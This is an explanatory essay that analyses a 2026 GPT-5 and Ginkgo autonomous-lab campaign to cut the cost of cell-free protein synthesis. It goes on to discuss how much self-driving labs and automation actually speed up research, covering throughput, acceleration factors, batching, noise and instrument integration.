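In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that builds robotic laboratories, published an unusually detailed record of an autonomous campaign, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed mixtures for making protein, and Ginkgo's robots tested about 36,000 of them in six months. The best mixture made protein for $422 per gram, 40 per cent less than the best published recipe ($698), and produced 27 per cent more protein per litre.

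According to the abstract, human intervention consisted largely of preparing, loading and unloading materials. The rest of the paper lists much more human work, including changes that may account for part of the headline result. All 52 authors work or have worked for the two companies, which paid for the study, and Ginkgo sells the equipment it used.

### Making protein without living cells

Biologists usually make a protein by putting its gene into living cells and growing them. In cell-free protein synthesis, they break cells open and use the contents, called lysate, in a small reaction. Enzymes copy a DNA template into RNA, and the cells' protein-making machinery uses the RNA to join amino acids into the protein. The mixture also needs nucleotides to build the RNA, a source of energy, salts, and a buffer to keep the acidity steady.

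The test protein was superfolder green fluorescent protein (sfGFP), a jellyfish protein that engineers have modified to fold easily. It glows green, so a plate reader can estimate how much of it a reaction has made. That amount, in grams per litre of reaction, is the titre. GPT-5's goal was to minimise the cost per gram:

cost per gram = cost of one litre of reaction ÷ titre

The recipe to beat came from Michael Jewett's laboratory. In *Design-driven optimization of low-cost reagent formulations*, Olsen, Copeland and colleagues (2026) tested 1,231 mixtures in about 175 hours of bench work, choosing them with statistical designs, active-learning software and their own knowledge of the chemistry. They wanted to cut the cost of the reagents (everything except lysate and DNA) and got it down to $143 per litre. Lysate and DNA then made up more than 90 per cent of the $1,676 per litre total. At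 a titre of 2.4 grams per litre, that total comes to $698 per gram. GPT-5's objective included the lysate and DNA, so the two campaigns minimised different costs.

### From a design file to a finished plate

GPT-5 wrote a file describing a plastic plate with 384 wells, rather than controlling the robots directly. Each of 78 mixtures filled four wells, and the others held controls and known amounts of purified sfGFP. The team then checked the file with a validation schema written in Pydantic, a Python library that tests data against rules. The schema checked the plate layout, the number of replicates, whether the reagents were in stock and whether the machines could dispense the volumes. The team generated twice as many designs as it needed because some failed these checks.

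Software used each valid file to set up a run of a protocol that Ginkgo's staff had written. Machines put 2 microlitres of a standard buffer into each well, added the reagents GPT-5 had chosen, then added fixed volumes of DNA and lysate to bring the total to 20 microlitres. Most plates then sat at 30 °C for 20 hours, although some waited up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy. A plate reader measured the glow, and software converted it to a titre by comparing it with wells that held known amounts of protein.

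The schema ensured that a design was complete and that the robots could carry it out. It did not check whether the mixture could make protein, and at least one plate that could not make any got through.

### Six rounds

The paper numbers its six rounds from Step 0 to Step 5.

| Step | Plates | Different mixtures | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 146 | 7,502 | GPT-5 started without example recipes or results |
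| 1 | 32 | 1,656 | Results from Step 0 |
| 2 | 64 | 3,586 | Some reagents that GPT-5 had requested |
| 3 | 48 | 3,211 | Tools, a published recipe, more data, new DNA and lysate |
| 4 | 62 | 4,244 | Same approach as Step 3 |
| 5 | 128 | 7,809 | A rubric for choosing among designs |

The first plates made some protein, which surprised both companies. But the standard deviation between replicates of the same mixture was often above 40 per cent of the mean. GPT-5 criticised this spread in the notebook entries it wrote for each design. Ginkgo's staff then tested the stock solutions by hand for precipitation and inaccurate dispensing. They diluted some stocks so that the dispenser could measure them more accurately, switched to a shorter-chain maltodextrin, and made the tyrosine solution more alkaline to keep the tyrosine dissolved. The median spread fell to 17 per cent of the mean.

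That repair made improvements easier to detect in the rest of the campaign. With four replicates of each mixture, the standard error of the difference between two mixtures with similar titres is the spread times √(2/4). At a spread of 40 per cent, this is about 28 per cent of the titre, so a real improvement of a quarter would be hard to see. At a spread of 17 per cent, the standard error is about 12 per cent.

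In Step 1, GPT-5 found cheaper mixtures with similar titres. It also requested so many new reagents in its notebook entries that the staff had it rank them. The staff bought those that were commercially available and added them for Steps 2 and 3. Most of the enzymes GPT-5 suggested could not be bought, so they were never tested. Costs fell and titres rose in Step 2, although GPT-5 used the new reagents sparingly.

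Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 different mixtures for the six steps, but the mixtures listed for each step add up to only 28,008. Mixtures repeated across steps can't explain the difference, because they would make the overall count smaller than the sum. The larger totals in the paper, 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates, cover the whole six months, of which steps 3 to 5 took only two. Smith and colleagues don't say what the additional plates, about a hundred, were for, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) assigns the larger totals to the six steps. The figure of almost 150,000 data points fits the larger total, because 36,000 mixtures in four wells each make 144,000.

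### Who did what

| Part of the campaign | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Chose the problem, the protein and cost per gram as the objective | No role |
| Allowed experiments | Wrote the schema, listed the reagents and bought new ones | Proposed more than 20 further reagents |
| Mixtures | Set the standard amounts of lysate and DNA | Chose the other ingredients and their amounts |
| Instrument protocols | Wrote all of them | No role |
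| Materials | Made lysate, DNA and stock solutions, and improved them | Pointed out the spread between replicates |
| Running plates | Loaded and unloaded materials, and monitored the machines remotely | No role |
| Analysis | Wrote the software link that returned results, and checked some conclusions | Compared results and proposed hypotheses |
| Retests | Tested promising mixtures in tubes by hand | Used results from retests in 96-well plates |

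According to the paper's statement of contributions, eight people prepared lysate, seven made the DNA template, five prepared stock solutions, eight loaded the machines or did manual experiments, and six monitored the laboratory remotely. Two ran the GPT-5 design work. The statement doesn't include hours, so it doesn't show how much labour the robots saved.

The team chose some of the divisions in the table. It decided not to have GPT-5 write instrument protocols, so that the model would work on the biology instead of debugging robots. Reshma Shetty, who co-founded Ginkgo and co-wrote the paper, said in an interview for *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) that the two companies considered several problems before settling on this one.

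### Why the jump in Step 3 has no single cause

Performance improved sharply in Step 3, when many mixtures beat the published recipe on cost in 384-well plates. Before that step, the team had given GPT-5 internet access, a computer, data-analysis software and the preprint of Olsen and colleagues' paper, which contained the recipe it was trying to beat. The results now included raw fluorescence readings, control measurements, dispensing errors and actual incubation times. The staff had also switched to a different DNA template and improved how they made lysate, and more of the reagents GPT-5 had requested were available.

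Smith and colleagues credit these changes together and don't report an experiment that separates them. Rerunning the best mixtures from Step 2 with the old and new materials would have been an easy way to show how much the DNA and lysate contributed. Measuring the effect of the preprint would have required a parallel series of designs by GPT-5 without access to it.

The winning recipe is close to the published one. It has the same ingredients, except that guanine replaces the nucleotide GMP. Olsen and colleagues had already found that guanine and ribose could replace GMP. The amounts differ more, with the new recipe using about a fifth as much of the nucleotide AMP and one and a half times as much of the sugar ribose. Buntz reports that Jewett called the result "broadly similar" to his own recipe and said it was hard to know how much his laboratory's publication had helped.

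There is some evidence that GPT-5 did not depend entirely on the preprint. Before receiving it, GPT-5 had suggested replacing nucleoside triphosphates, an expensive form of the building blocks for RNA, with cheaper monophosphates. This change was central to Olsen and colleagues' savings. It was a good suggestion for this problem but is weak evidence of a new discovery, because three of the nine older recipes in their comparison already used monophosphates and GPT-5 could have learned the idea from earlier literature.

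### What the 40 per cent compares

Smith and colleagues took the earlier recipe's cost and titre from Olsen and colleagues' paper, and estimated its titre in 384-well plates from a graph in the same paper. They don't report testing the recipe with Ginkgo's own lysate and DNA.

The same recipe can give very different titres in different laboratories. When Olsen and colleagues remade the nine older recipes, one reported at 4.0 grams per litre gave 1.0, and another reported at 0.7 gave 1.1. Their own recipe varied less, with titres within about 9 per cent of one another at three sites that each used their own lysate and reagents. The 27 per cent gain is therefore probably more than ordinary variation between sites, but Ginkgo made its lysate by a different process and had improved it during the campaign. A rerun would have shown how much of the gain came from the recipe.

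The cost figure also combines several changes. At $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre, a litre of the new reaction costs about $1,283, or $393 less than a litre of the old one. The paper reports a reagent cost of $26 per gram, down from $60. If that figure refers to the same recipe, reagents account for only about $64 of the $393, and the other $329 or so comes from using less lysate and DNA. The standard reaction in Ginkgo's protocol contained 25 per cent lysate and 5 nanomolar DNA, compared with 30 per cent and 8.7 nanomolar in the published recipe.

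Those smaller amounts alone would have cut the cost from $698 to about $560 per gram if the titre had stayed the same. That is half of the total reduction, and people set those amounts. GPT-5 still deserves some credit for that half, because using less lysate can lower the titre, yet its mixtures made more protein. Smith and colleagues used Olsen and colleagues' unit prices for lysate and DNA, so the $422 doesn't reflect what Ginkgo's own lysate cost to make.

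### The best recipe depends on the container

The robots screened mixtures in 384-well plates, but the $422 figure comes from tests in 2-millilitre tubes. This table gives the average titres of the six recipes that Smith and colleagues highlight, with letters replacing the recipes' long identifiers.

| Recipe | Cost per gram in tubes | Titre in tubes (g/L) | Titre in 96-well plates (g/L) | Titre in 384-well plates (g/L) |
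|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published recipe | $698 | 2.39 | Not given | About 0.25 |
| A | $422 | 3.04 | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| B | $425 | 3.01 | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| C | $430 | 3.04 | 1.52 | 0.72 |
| D | $446 | 2.92 | 1.31 | 0.49 |
| E | $466 | 2.77 | 1.28 | 0.78 |
| F | $470 | 2.75 | 2.00 | 0.53 |

Recipe A is the cheapest in tubes but has the lowest titre of the six in both kinds of plate. Recipe F has the lowest titre in tubes and the highest in 96-well plates. A, B and C are too close to rank in tubes, and E's lead in 384-well plates means little because its standard deviation there was 0.58. A and F differ much more clearly in the 384-well plates, at 0.29 ± 0.01 and 0.53 ± 0.07.

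Oxygen is the likely reason. The reaction uses oxygen to regenerate its energy supply, and a tube exposes about five times as much surface per unit of volume as a well in a 384-well plate. The team also shook the tubes, while most of the 384-well plates stood still under aluminium seals. Olsen and colleagues had already found that their recipe was sensitive to oxygen supply, and reached 3.7 grams per litre by feeding pure oxygen into a small reactor.

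The choice of container also affects cost. If a litre of mixture costs the same in either container, recipe A costs about $4,400 per gram in a 384-well plate and recipe C about $1,800. C is the better recipe for a robotic laboratory, and Smith and colleagues describe it as the most balanced. People grouped the top mixtures from Step 3 by composition, picked a varied set, and tested it in the other containers. If they had relied on the 384-well results alone, they would have missed A's advantage in tubes.

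### How good were the designs?

In Steps 0 to 2, the team used another language model to choose among the valid designs. They told it to act as a principal investigator, the scientist who leads a laboratory, and it criticised each design and its justification. The best mixtures came from both high-scoring and low-scoring designs. In Steps 3 and 4, the team chose valid designs at random, and the cost kept falling. Smith and colleagues don't consider this a conclusive test, but it gives little reason to trust a model's opinion of an experiment before the result is known. In Step 5, the team graded GPT-5's reasoning against a rubric that experts had written to encourage thorough analysis and varied mixtures. Titres rose again, but the step had no comparison group without the rubric.

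After running the 480 plates, the team found that two had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 had overridden the required volume of buffer to make room for more reagents, so the wells held more than 20 microlitres. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* (2026) describes what seems to be the same design, in which GPT-5 had specified a negative volume of water. Ginkgo's staff noticed the problem and ran the design anyway at the larger volume. In the other plate, a unit-conversion error in GPT-5's code left glucose and ribose as the only added reagents, and the wells made no protein.

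Two in 480 is a low error rate, but it covers only designs that passed validation, and the paper doesn't report how many the schema rejected. The rate also doesn't measure whether a design was informative, since a valid design can still waste 384 wells on a poor idea.

GPT-5 also tried to explain the results, with guidance from people who later checked its calculations. It concluded, for example, that the additive spermidine raises titres. In Step 5 the median titre was 0.253 grams per litre with spermidine and 0.131 without. But GPT-5 had chosen the mixtures, so those with spermidine may have differed in other ways. Also, neither of the two cheapest recipes in tubes contains spermidine. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's explanations plausible and say that further experiments are needed.

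The team also tested recipe E on twelve other proteins. Six were visible on a gel, which separates proteins by size, and a more sensitive test detected nine. The paper gives no results for the published recipe on the same twelve, so this doesn't show which recipe is more versatile. Shetty wasn't surprised that the result was specific to sfGFP. "You get what you screen for", she told Buntz in *Ginkgo co-founder Reshma Shetty on autonomous labs, AI-designed experiments* (2026), adding that GPT-5 would have reached a different answer if the goal had been a panel of proteins. Ginkgo Bioworks now sells the mixture, and the page for its *CFPS Economy kit* advertises titres above 1 gram per litre, about a third of the best result in tubes.

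### What each view can take from the case

The campaign is good evidence for the engineering view. GPT-5 designed hundreds of valid plates, the robots ran them, and the results improved over six rounds. Much of the human work was preparing and loading materials, which King would not count as supplying the decisive idea. The problems with the stock solutions are harder to fit with this view, because GPT-5 noticed the unreliable results but people had to find the causes by examining liquids and dispensers.

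In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, calls making laboratory tests cheaper and faster an engineering problem and designing biology a science problem. The other camps might accept that distinction. He also says that GPT-5 beat the record because it could run experiments, not because it was so smart. Kelly has a commercial interest in laboratories, but his claim about the model is modest.

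The campaign also fits the view that physical experiments set the pace. GPT-5 needed about an hour to analyse results and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American, while a typical plate took 20 hours to incubate. Six rounds of analysis and incubation would fit into about a week. The campaign took six months because the laboratory had to run hundreds of plates and people had to prepare and improve the materials, although the paper doesn't break down the time. Faster design software would have saved very little of those six months. The team had also picked a protein with a quick and unambiguous signal, so a disease that takes months to develop in an animal would be a much harder test.

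People chose the problem, repaired the stock solutions and made the changes before Step 3. These contributions can be cited as evidence of the need for human judgement, but they don't show that only people could have made them. Nobody asked GPT-5 to choose the problem, and the team deliberately kept it away from the instrument protocols.

Jewett also objected that GPT-5 had robots to run about 30,000 tests, while his students ran 1,231 by hand. He asked who would design the better recipe if both sides had robots. Ginkgo planned a contest to find out, according to Zhang (张, 2026), in *AI杀入科学家“主场”！OpenAI智能体将挑战人类蛋白质设计*. Jewett was originally going to face OpenAI's agents alone, but in September Ginkgo opened the contest to any scientist. It is due to start in mid-October and end late in the year. Ginkgo's robots are to test both sides' recipes for three proteins, beginning with sfGFP. The later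 rounds also take into account whether the protein folds correctly, which a low cost per gram does not guarantee.

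## How much faster automation makes research

Faster design software would have saved the GPT-5 campaign very little time. How much a faster laboratory would speed up a project depends on why the experiments are slow and how much of the work happens outside the lab.

### Samples per day and rounds per year

A laboratory's throughput, the number of experiments it completes per unit of time, doesn't determine how often it can act on what it has learned. For example, a laboratory might make 10,000 samples of a protective coating every day but have to age each one for a week to see whether it cracks. If each round waits for the results of the last, the laboratory can complete at most 52 rounds a year, with up to 70,000 samples in each. Twice as many robots would double the number of samples per round, but the limit would still be 52 rounds. The laboratory could instead start a batch every day,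 but it would have to design each one without the results of the previous six. The longest sequence of batches in which each uses the results of the one before would still be about 52 a year.

In *Combinatorial materials synthesis*, Gregoire, Zhou and Haber call the delay between requesting a new material and getting it "latency". Their inkjet method prints mixtures of metal-containing inks onto glass plates and bakes up to 200 plates a day, or about 400,000 materials, in large furnaces. They rate its throughput as good but its latency as poor, because using an ingredient that isn't already in the printer means preparing the machine again. Robots that mix solutions one at a time make far fewer materials. They respond almost immediately, but only within a narrow range of chemistry.

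Slow reactions can also keep a machine well below its top speed. In *Performance metrics to unleash the power of self-driving labs*, Volk and Abolhasani (2024) describe one of their own systems, which runs reactions in tiny droplets inside narrow tubes. It could take more than 1,200 measurements an hour, but the rate was closer to 100 for the longer reactions they studied. They want laboratories to publish both rates.

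Research on computers can have much shorter rounds. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents try to improve training methods for machine-learning models, and each trial in one of the test problems is limited to 600 seconds. An agent could run up to 144 such trials a day, nearly three times as many rounds as the coating laboratory gets in a year.

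### When only part of a project gets faster

Amdahl's law, which comes from computing, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up. If a share p of a project becomes s times faster, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose bench work takes 80 per cent of a project's time and robots make it 100 times faster. The whole project becomes about 4.8 times faster, or 1/(0.2 + 0.008). Infinitely fast robots would only raise that to 5. The remaining work of reading, planning, analysis and writing grows from 20 per cent of the project's time to 96 per cent.

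If AI did all of that other work instantly but nobody automated the bench, the project would become only 1.25 times faster. On these numbers, physical experiments are the main limit in a laboratory without robots and a minor one in a laboratory with very good robots.

The 80 per cent is an assumption, and so is the idea that robots can speed up all of it. Robots can speed up handling, such as pipetting, but not the time spent waiting for a sample to age. If handling takes 50 per cent of the project's time and waiting takes 30, making the handling 100 times faster makes the whole project only about twice as fast.

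Changing the experiment itself can sometimes remove the waiting. Stein and Gregoire (2019), in *Progress and prospects for accelerating materials science with automated and autonomous workflows*, describe a project by Li and colleagues on how alloys change when heated for a long time. An array of nanometre-sized reactors produced the same data in about an hour as heating ordinary samples for more than 500 days, making that step at least 12,000 times faster. The whole workflow took about a day, so the overall speedup was closer to 500 times. The overall speedup was still large because heating had taken up almost all the time in the traditional experiment.

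Stein and Gregoire point out that a gain like this is a gain in discovery only if people would have chosen equally useful experiments and obtained equally good data by hand. They also find that manual steps at the start and end of automated workflows often limit throughput.

### Needing fewer experiments

A loop can also save time by choosing its experiments well. The usual measure of this is the acceleration factor:

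acceleration factor = experiments the comparison strategy needs ÷ experiments the loop needs

Both counts are the number of experiments needed to reach the same target. If random search needs 120 experiments to reach a 90 per cent yield and the loop needs 20, the acceleration factor is 6, however long each experiment takes.

Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, searched a database of scientific papers for "self-driving lab" and found 111 studies. About 40 per cent of them measured the lab's performance against another strategy. The survey lists 33 acceleration factors, which range from 1.3 to 100 with a median of 6. About half lie between 3 and 18.

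Only seven of the 33 factors come from physical experiments on both sides of the comparison. Another seven come from computer models and 19 from replays, in which software searches a table of old results, each hidden until the software selects that experiment. Replays are easy to repeat hundreds of times, but the software can choose only experiments that somebody has already run, and researchers can tune it on the same data. The highest factor, 100, comes from a replay of this kind. MacLeod and colleagues fitted a model to data on thin palladium films, and the loop achieved in 100 simulated steps what random search achieved in 10,000.

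The comparison strategy matters too. Sorting the survey's factors by strategy gives this table.

| Comparison strategy | Number of factors | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search | 19 | 2 to 100 | 5 |
| A grid or similar fixed plan | 6 | 2.5 to 61 | 35 |
| Another algorithm | 6 | 1.4 to 20 | 6.5 |
| People | 2 | Both 1.3 | 1.3 |

The groups are small and cover different problems, so the strategies may not explain all of the difference. Most of these figures measure a loop's advantage over a method that ignores its own results, and few chemists work that way. Of the two factors involving people, one compares them with random search. The other comes from a simulation by Nakayama and colleagues that varied only temperature. Experts found the best temperature in 13 or 14 trials, and a Bayesian optimiser with well-chosen settings found it in ten.

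People should do relatively well with a single variable, so 1.3 may be too low for harder problems. Adesiji and colleagues also describe a contest that Shields and colleagues ran between an optimiser and 50 expert chemists, on a reaction with a ten-dimensional search space. The chemists' yields were 15 per cent higher over the first five experiments, but the optimiser had overtaken them by the fifteenth. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, and none of the chemists found them. The acceleration factor here could be below 1 for someone who wants a decent yield quickly, but it is undefined for someone who wants the best conditions, because the chemists never reached that target.

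The speedup factor can change with the target, even when the data stay the same. Gongora and colleagues compared a closed-loop search for tough 3D-printed structures with a grid search. The factor was 18 when the target was the grid's best result and 56 when the target was the loop's best result within a time budget.

Publication bias probably inflates the median, though nobody knows by how much. None of the 33 factors is below 1, although optimisers sometimes do worse than the method they are compared with. A group whose algorithm does worse than random search has little reason to report it, and most of the 111 studies reported no comparison. The seven fully physical comparisons have a median of 18, higher than the rest, but four of them used a grid or a similar plan as the baseline.

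### Six times and a hundred times

Journalists and laboratories often quote much larger numbers. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, uses robots to mix, bake and X-ray inorganic powders day and night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that it now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. AlphaFlow, a system at North Carolina State University that grows coated nanoparticles, produces data as fast as more than 100 researchers working at once, according to *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* (Alsaiari, 2025).

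These figures measure how fast a laboratory runs experiments, while the acceleration factor measures how well it chooses them, so they don't conflict with a median acceleration factor of 6. A laboratory that ran experiments 100 times as fast as a person but chose them at random would have an acceleration factor of 1 against random search. A laboratory that chose very well could have a high factor even if a graduate student did each experiment by hand. Neither number measures whether the results are correct or worth having, and in the A-Lab people still set the direction of research.

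In the project where bench work takes 80 per cent of the time, research would speed up by much less than the 600 times you get by multiplying the two figures.

| Change to the bench work | Gain for the whole project |
|---|---|
| Acceleration factor of 1.3 | 1.2 times |
| Acceleration factor of 6 | 3.0 times |
| Each experiment 100 times faster | 4.8 times |
| Acceleration factor of 6 and each experiment 100 times faster | 5.0 times |

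Once the robots are very fast, choosing better experiments saves almost no time in this example, but it may still save a lot of money on materials.

High throughput can also reduce the acceleration factor. Adesiji and colleagues compared a loop's best result with random search's best after the same number of experiments. The loop's advantage peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable and then shrinks, because random search keeps improving while the loop has little room left to improve. If a laboratory can test most of the possibilities anyway, the order in which it tests them doesn't matter much.

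### Why robots can't test everything

A laboratory can rarely test most of the possible combinations of settings, because their number grows exponentially with the number of variables. With k settings for each of d variables, there are kᵈ combinations. The table assumes ten settings per variable.

| Variables | Combinations | Time at 10,000 a day | Time at 1,000,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100,000 | 10 days | 2.4 hours |
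| 7 | 10 million | 2.7 years | 10 days |
| 10 | 10 billion | 2,700 years | 27 years |

A laboratory that becomes 100 times faster can cover two more variables in the same time. A chemist can add two variables to a problem in a minute by asking whether the order of mixing matters and whether a different solvent would help.

Gregoire and colleagues recall that by the end of the twentieth century, machines could make and measure many materials in parallel, but discoveries in materials science did not speed up in proportion, contrary to expectations. One reason is that a realistic search covers millions to billions of recipes, so a technique that makes between 10 and 10,000 materials a day would have to run for years or decades to cover a meaningful part of it. Researchers also learned less from each automated experiment than from one a person had designed to test a hypothesis. And a better material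 is often only one part of a device, whose performance may depend just as much on the interfaces between its materials.

Loops that learn from their results can skip most of the combinations, as long as similar settings give similar results. Adesiji and colleagues conclude that acceleration factors tend to rise with the number of variables, which they call a "blessing of dimensionality". The evidence is thin. In their list, the median factor is 2.5 for problems with up to three variables, 10 for four variables and about 7 for five or more. In their simulations, the number of experiments a loop needed rose in proportion to how steeply the results changed between settings, and a material that works only within a tiny range of conditions is hard to find with any method.

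### Batches

Since slow tests limit the number of rounds, laboratories try to do more in each round. *Batch Bayesian optimization of attosecond betatron pulses from laser wakefield acceleration* (2026) compares batches of one, four and eight in a search that uses physics simulations instead of laboratory experiments. Running one simulation at a time took about eight rounds to match what batches of four achieved in two. Each round took a little over four hours, so the totals were about 35 hours and 8 hours. Batches of eight were no faster than batches of four and used twice as much computation per round.

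Batches have diminishing returns because the software has to choose every experiment in a batch before it sees any of the results. *Feasibility-Driven Trust Region Bayesian Optimization* (2025) reports that larger batches generally need more evaluations to make the same progress. Some methods reduce these extra evaluations by lowering the score of candidates close to ones already in the batch. A batch also takes as long as its slowest experiment. *Bayesian Optimization for Self-Driving Materials Laboratories* (2026) describes asynchronous methods, which update the model whenever a result arrives and are only beginning to appear in materials research.

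Making samples in parallel doesn't help much if an instrument has to measure them one at a time. Slautin and Kalinin (2026), in *Sequential versus Manifold Bayesian Optimization under Realistic Experimental Time Constraints*, model laboratories that make a whole range of alloys in one go. Suppose making one sample takes time T₁, measuring it takes T₂, and the laboratory can make M samples in the time it takes to make one. The time per sample, relative to working one at a time, is then

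(T₁ + M T₂) / (M (T₁ + T₂))

If a laboratory makes samples in batches of 15, and a batch takes ten hours to make and each sample one hour to measure, it gets through samples 6.6 times faster than when it made them one at a time. If making the batch takes one hour and measuring each sample takes ten, it is only 1.09 times faster.

Slautin and Kalinin also simulated searches through three-element alloys, scoring each strategy by how quickly the model's uncertainty and errors fell. Choosing samples one at a time worked better unless batching cut the time per sample by at least 30 to 40 per cent. So batches would help the laboratory with slow synthesis, but the one with slow measurement would do better to buy a second instrument.

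### Noise and reagents

Fast experiments are less useful if they are noisy. The random error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so halving it takes four replicates of every mixture. A laboratory that runs 10,000 samples a day could then test only 2,500 different mixtures a day. A machine 100 times faster than a careful chemist but ten times noisier would need 100 replicates to match the chemist's precision, so it would be no faster overall. Volk and Abolhasani argue that high throughput often can't make up for imprecise experiments.

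Speed doesn't make reagents cheaper either. At an assumed $5 a sample, 10,000 samples a day cost $50,000 a day. Smaller experiments can lower this cost, and Alsaiari writes that AlphaFlow used less than one five-hundredth of the material that conventional methods need. But Volk and Abolhasani warn that many processes developed at this scale are hard to reproduce in useful quantities. Similarly, the best protein recipe in the GPT-5 campaign depended on the container. *Return on Experiment* (2026) also criticises counting experiments, because the count doesn't show how much a laboratory learned for the resources it used.

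### Faster data from flowing reactions

Some recent work gets more data from each experiment instead of running more experiments. Many self-driving laboratories pump chemicals through a heated tube and measure what comes out. They normally let the output settle before taking a reading. For a ten-minute reaction, they wait 20 to 30 minutes for each measurement, according to Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University in AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs*.

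Abolhasani's group now changes the flow continuously and measures throughout. In the version Alsaiari describes, the reaction makes cadmium selenide quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. The laboratory keeps the temperatures and the mixture fixed while it steadily lengthens the time the liquid spends in the tube. An equation then converts each reading into the result a settled experiment would have given. This works only if neighbouring portions of liquid hardly mix, so the group built a coiled reactor with sharp bends to keep them apart. When the group checked the method against ordinary experiments, the colour and colour purity agreed to within 1 per cent.

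NC State's *Researchers Hit 'Fast Forward' on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025) reports at least 10 times more data. A 2025 conference abstract from the Materials Research Society (MRS) reports a gain of more than 100-fold. Alsaiari compares 15 data points from the ordinary method with at least 720 from the new one in the same time, at least a 48-fold gain. All three figures count readings. The 720 readings come from only 15 combinations of temperature and mixture, and two readings taken seconds apart are nearly identical, so the second adds much less information to a surrogate model. The method is excellent for studying the effect of reaction time, but it tests new mixtures no faster than an ordinary experiment of the same length.

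The data were still useful. The group trained a model on the 15 runs and then used it to make dots of four different colours. In all four campaigns, the first experiment hit the target colour. Getting the purest version took five experiments for three of the colours and ten for the other. In these follow-up experiments, the laboratory waited for the output to settle, as is usual. *Dynamic flow experiments for Bayesian optimization of a single process objective* (Florit, Nandiwale and colleagues, 2024) had already combined continuous changes with the optimisation itself for chemical reactions.

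### Cheaper tests

When the important test is slow or expensive, a laboratory can use a quicker one to decide which samples to run it on. In *Multi-stage Bayesian optimisation for dynamic decision-making in self-driving labs* (Torresi and Friederich, 2025), the software uses measurements taken partway through a process to decide what to do next. Over a wide range of scenarios, this method found good solutions sooner than waiting for the final result each time, and the solutions were better. In the coating example, if a reading on the second day predicted cracking, the laboratory could start a new round without waiting for the end of the week.

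*Bayesian Optimization over Multiple Experimental Fidelities Accelerates Automated Discovery of Drug Molecules* (McDonald, Koscher and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to drug discovery. In each weekly round, the software chooses which molecules to test and which of three tests to use, within a budget of 10 units. Docking, a computer prediction of how well a molecule fits its target protein, uses 0.01 units. A laboratory test at a single dose uses 0.2, and a full test over many doses uses 1. The weekly budget is therefore enough for 1,000 docking runs or ten full tests.

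McDonald and colleagues first tried this on existing data for five drug targets. For one of them, the mixed strategy found the strongest molecules about 30 per cent faster than the next best method. A simple funnel from cheap to expensive tests worked better when the cheap tests predicted the full test very well, and using only full tests was best when they predicted it badly. The single-dose results in this trial were calculated from the full-test results, so real ones may be less informative.

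The group then ran the method on a robotic platform to look for new inhibitors of histone deacetylase, an enzyme involved in some cancers. The system docked more than 3,500 molecules and made and tested more than 120. People made and checked the handful it selected for full testing. Several were potent and lacked the chemical group that makes existing drugs of this type hard to deliver safely.

With the cheap tests, the laboratory could consider far more molecules in each weekly round. How much that helps depends on how well the cheap tests predict the expensive one, which a laboratory can learn only by running both kinds. In the trial on existing data, the software started with results from all three tests for 5 per cent of the molecules.

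## Connecting instruments and recovering from faults

A laboratory can run experiments 100 times as fast as a person only while every machine works and passes its samples and data to the next. Sisson reports that when the A-Lab was new, its staff had to rig a fake finger to one machine so the robots could start it.

Most incompatibilities are less visible. *UniLabOS* (2025), a paper on a laboratory operating system from the Chinese company DP Technology and several universities, lists instruments that connect through old serial ports, USB, Ethernet or a manufacturer's own protocol. These instruments save results as plain tables, XML or binary files, with inconsistent labels. A new device often needs its own driver, a program that translates between it and a computer, plus fragile code to connect the driver to everything else. Researchers often keep calibration records and room conditions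 in free-text notes, or lose them.

### One sample, three machines

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a new oxide. A liquid handler, a robot that dispenses measured volumes, mixes two metal-salt solutions in a ceramic crucible. A robotic arm carries the crucible to a furnace, which bakes the mixture, and then to an X-ray diffractometer. The diffractometer measures how the product scatters X-rays so that software can identify its crystals.

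Before the liquid handler starts, the software needs the position of every bottle and crucible, the volume left in each bottle, the concentration of each solution and the settings for each liquid. In *Navigating the path to autonomy*, Robertson, Shkrob and colleagues (2026) report that at Argonne National Laboratory they had to change the pipetting speed by a factor of ten for sticky liquids. The right speed also depended on the size of the pipette tip.

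The arm then needs the crucible's position, shape and weight, and the software has to check that the furnace has a free space and is cool enough to open. Liquid handlers usually work with plastic plates, which would melt in the furnace, so somebody also has to find a container that suits both machines or add a step to transfer the mixture.

If the furnace holds eight crucibles, the scheduler has to either wait for a full load, while the first mixture dries out, or run the furnace partly empty. Scheduling can fail even when every machine works. If the arm picks up a new crucible while the furnace is full of baked ones, it can't put the new crucible in or take a baked one out. AlabOS, an earlier laboratory operating system described in *UniLabOS*, avoids such deadlocks by reserving equipment.

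A furnace controls the temperature at its own sensor, so the crucible may be cooler than the 900 °C specified in the recipe. The software needs a calibration that relates the two temperatures and a log of the temperatures the furnace reached. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends keeping both the planned recipe and the record of what happened.

Moving the product to the diffractometer is harder for a robot. The furnace may leave a solid lump, but the diffractometer needs a flat layer of fine powder in its own holder. A chemist would grind the lump, tap the powder out and press it flat, and might not write any of this down. A robot needs a command for every movement and some way to check that the powder left the crucible. The diffractometer then saves a file, which the software has to link to the right crucible, mixture and baking record. If two crucibles are swapped, the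 measurements will still be accurate, but the software will link them to the wrong records.

### The Model Hardware Standard

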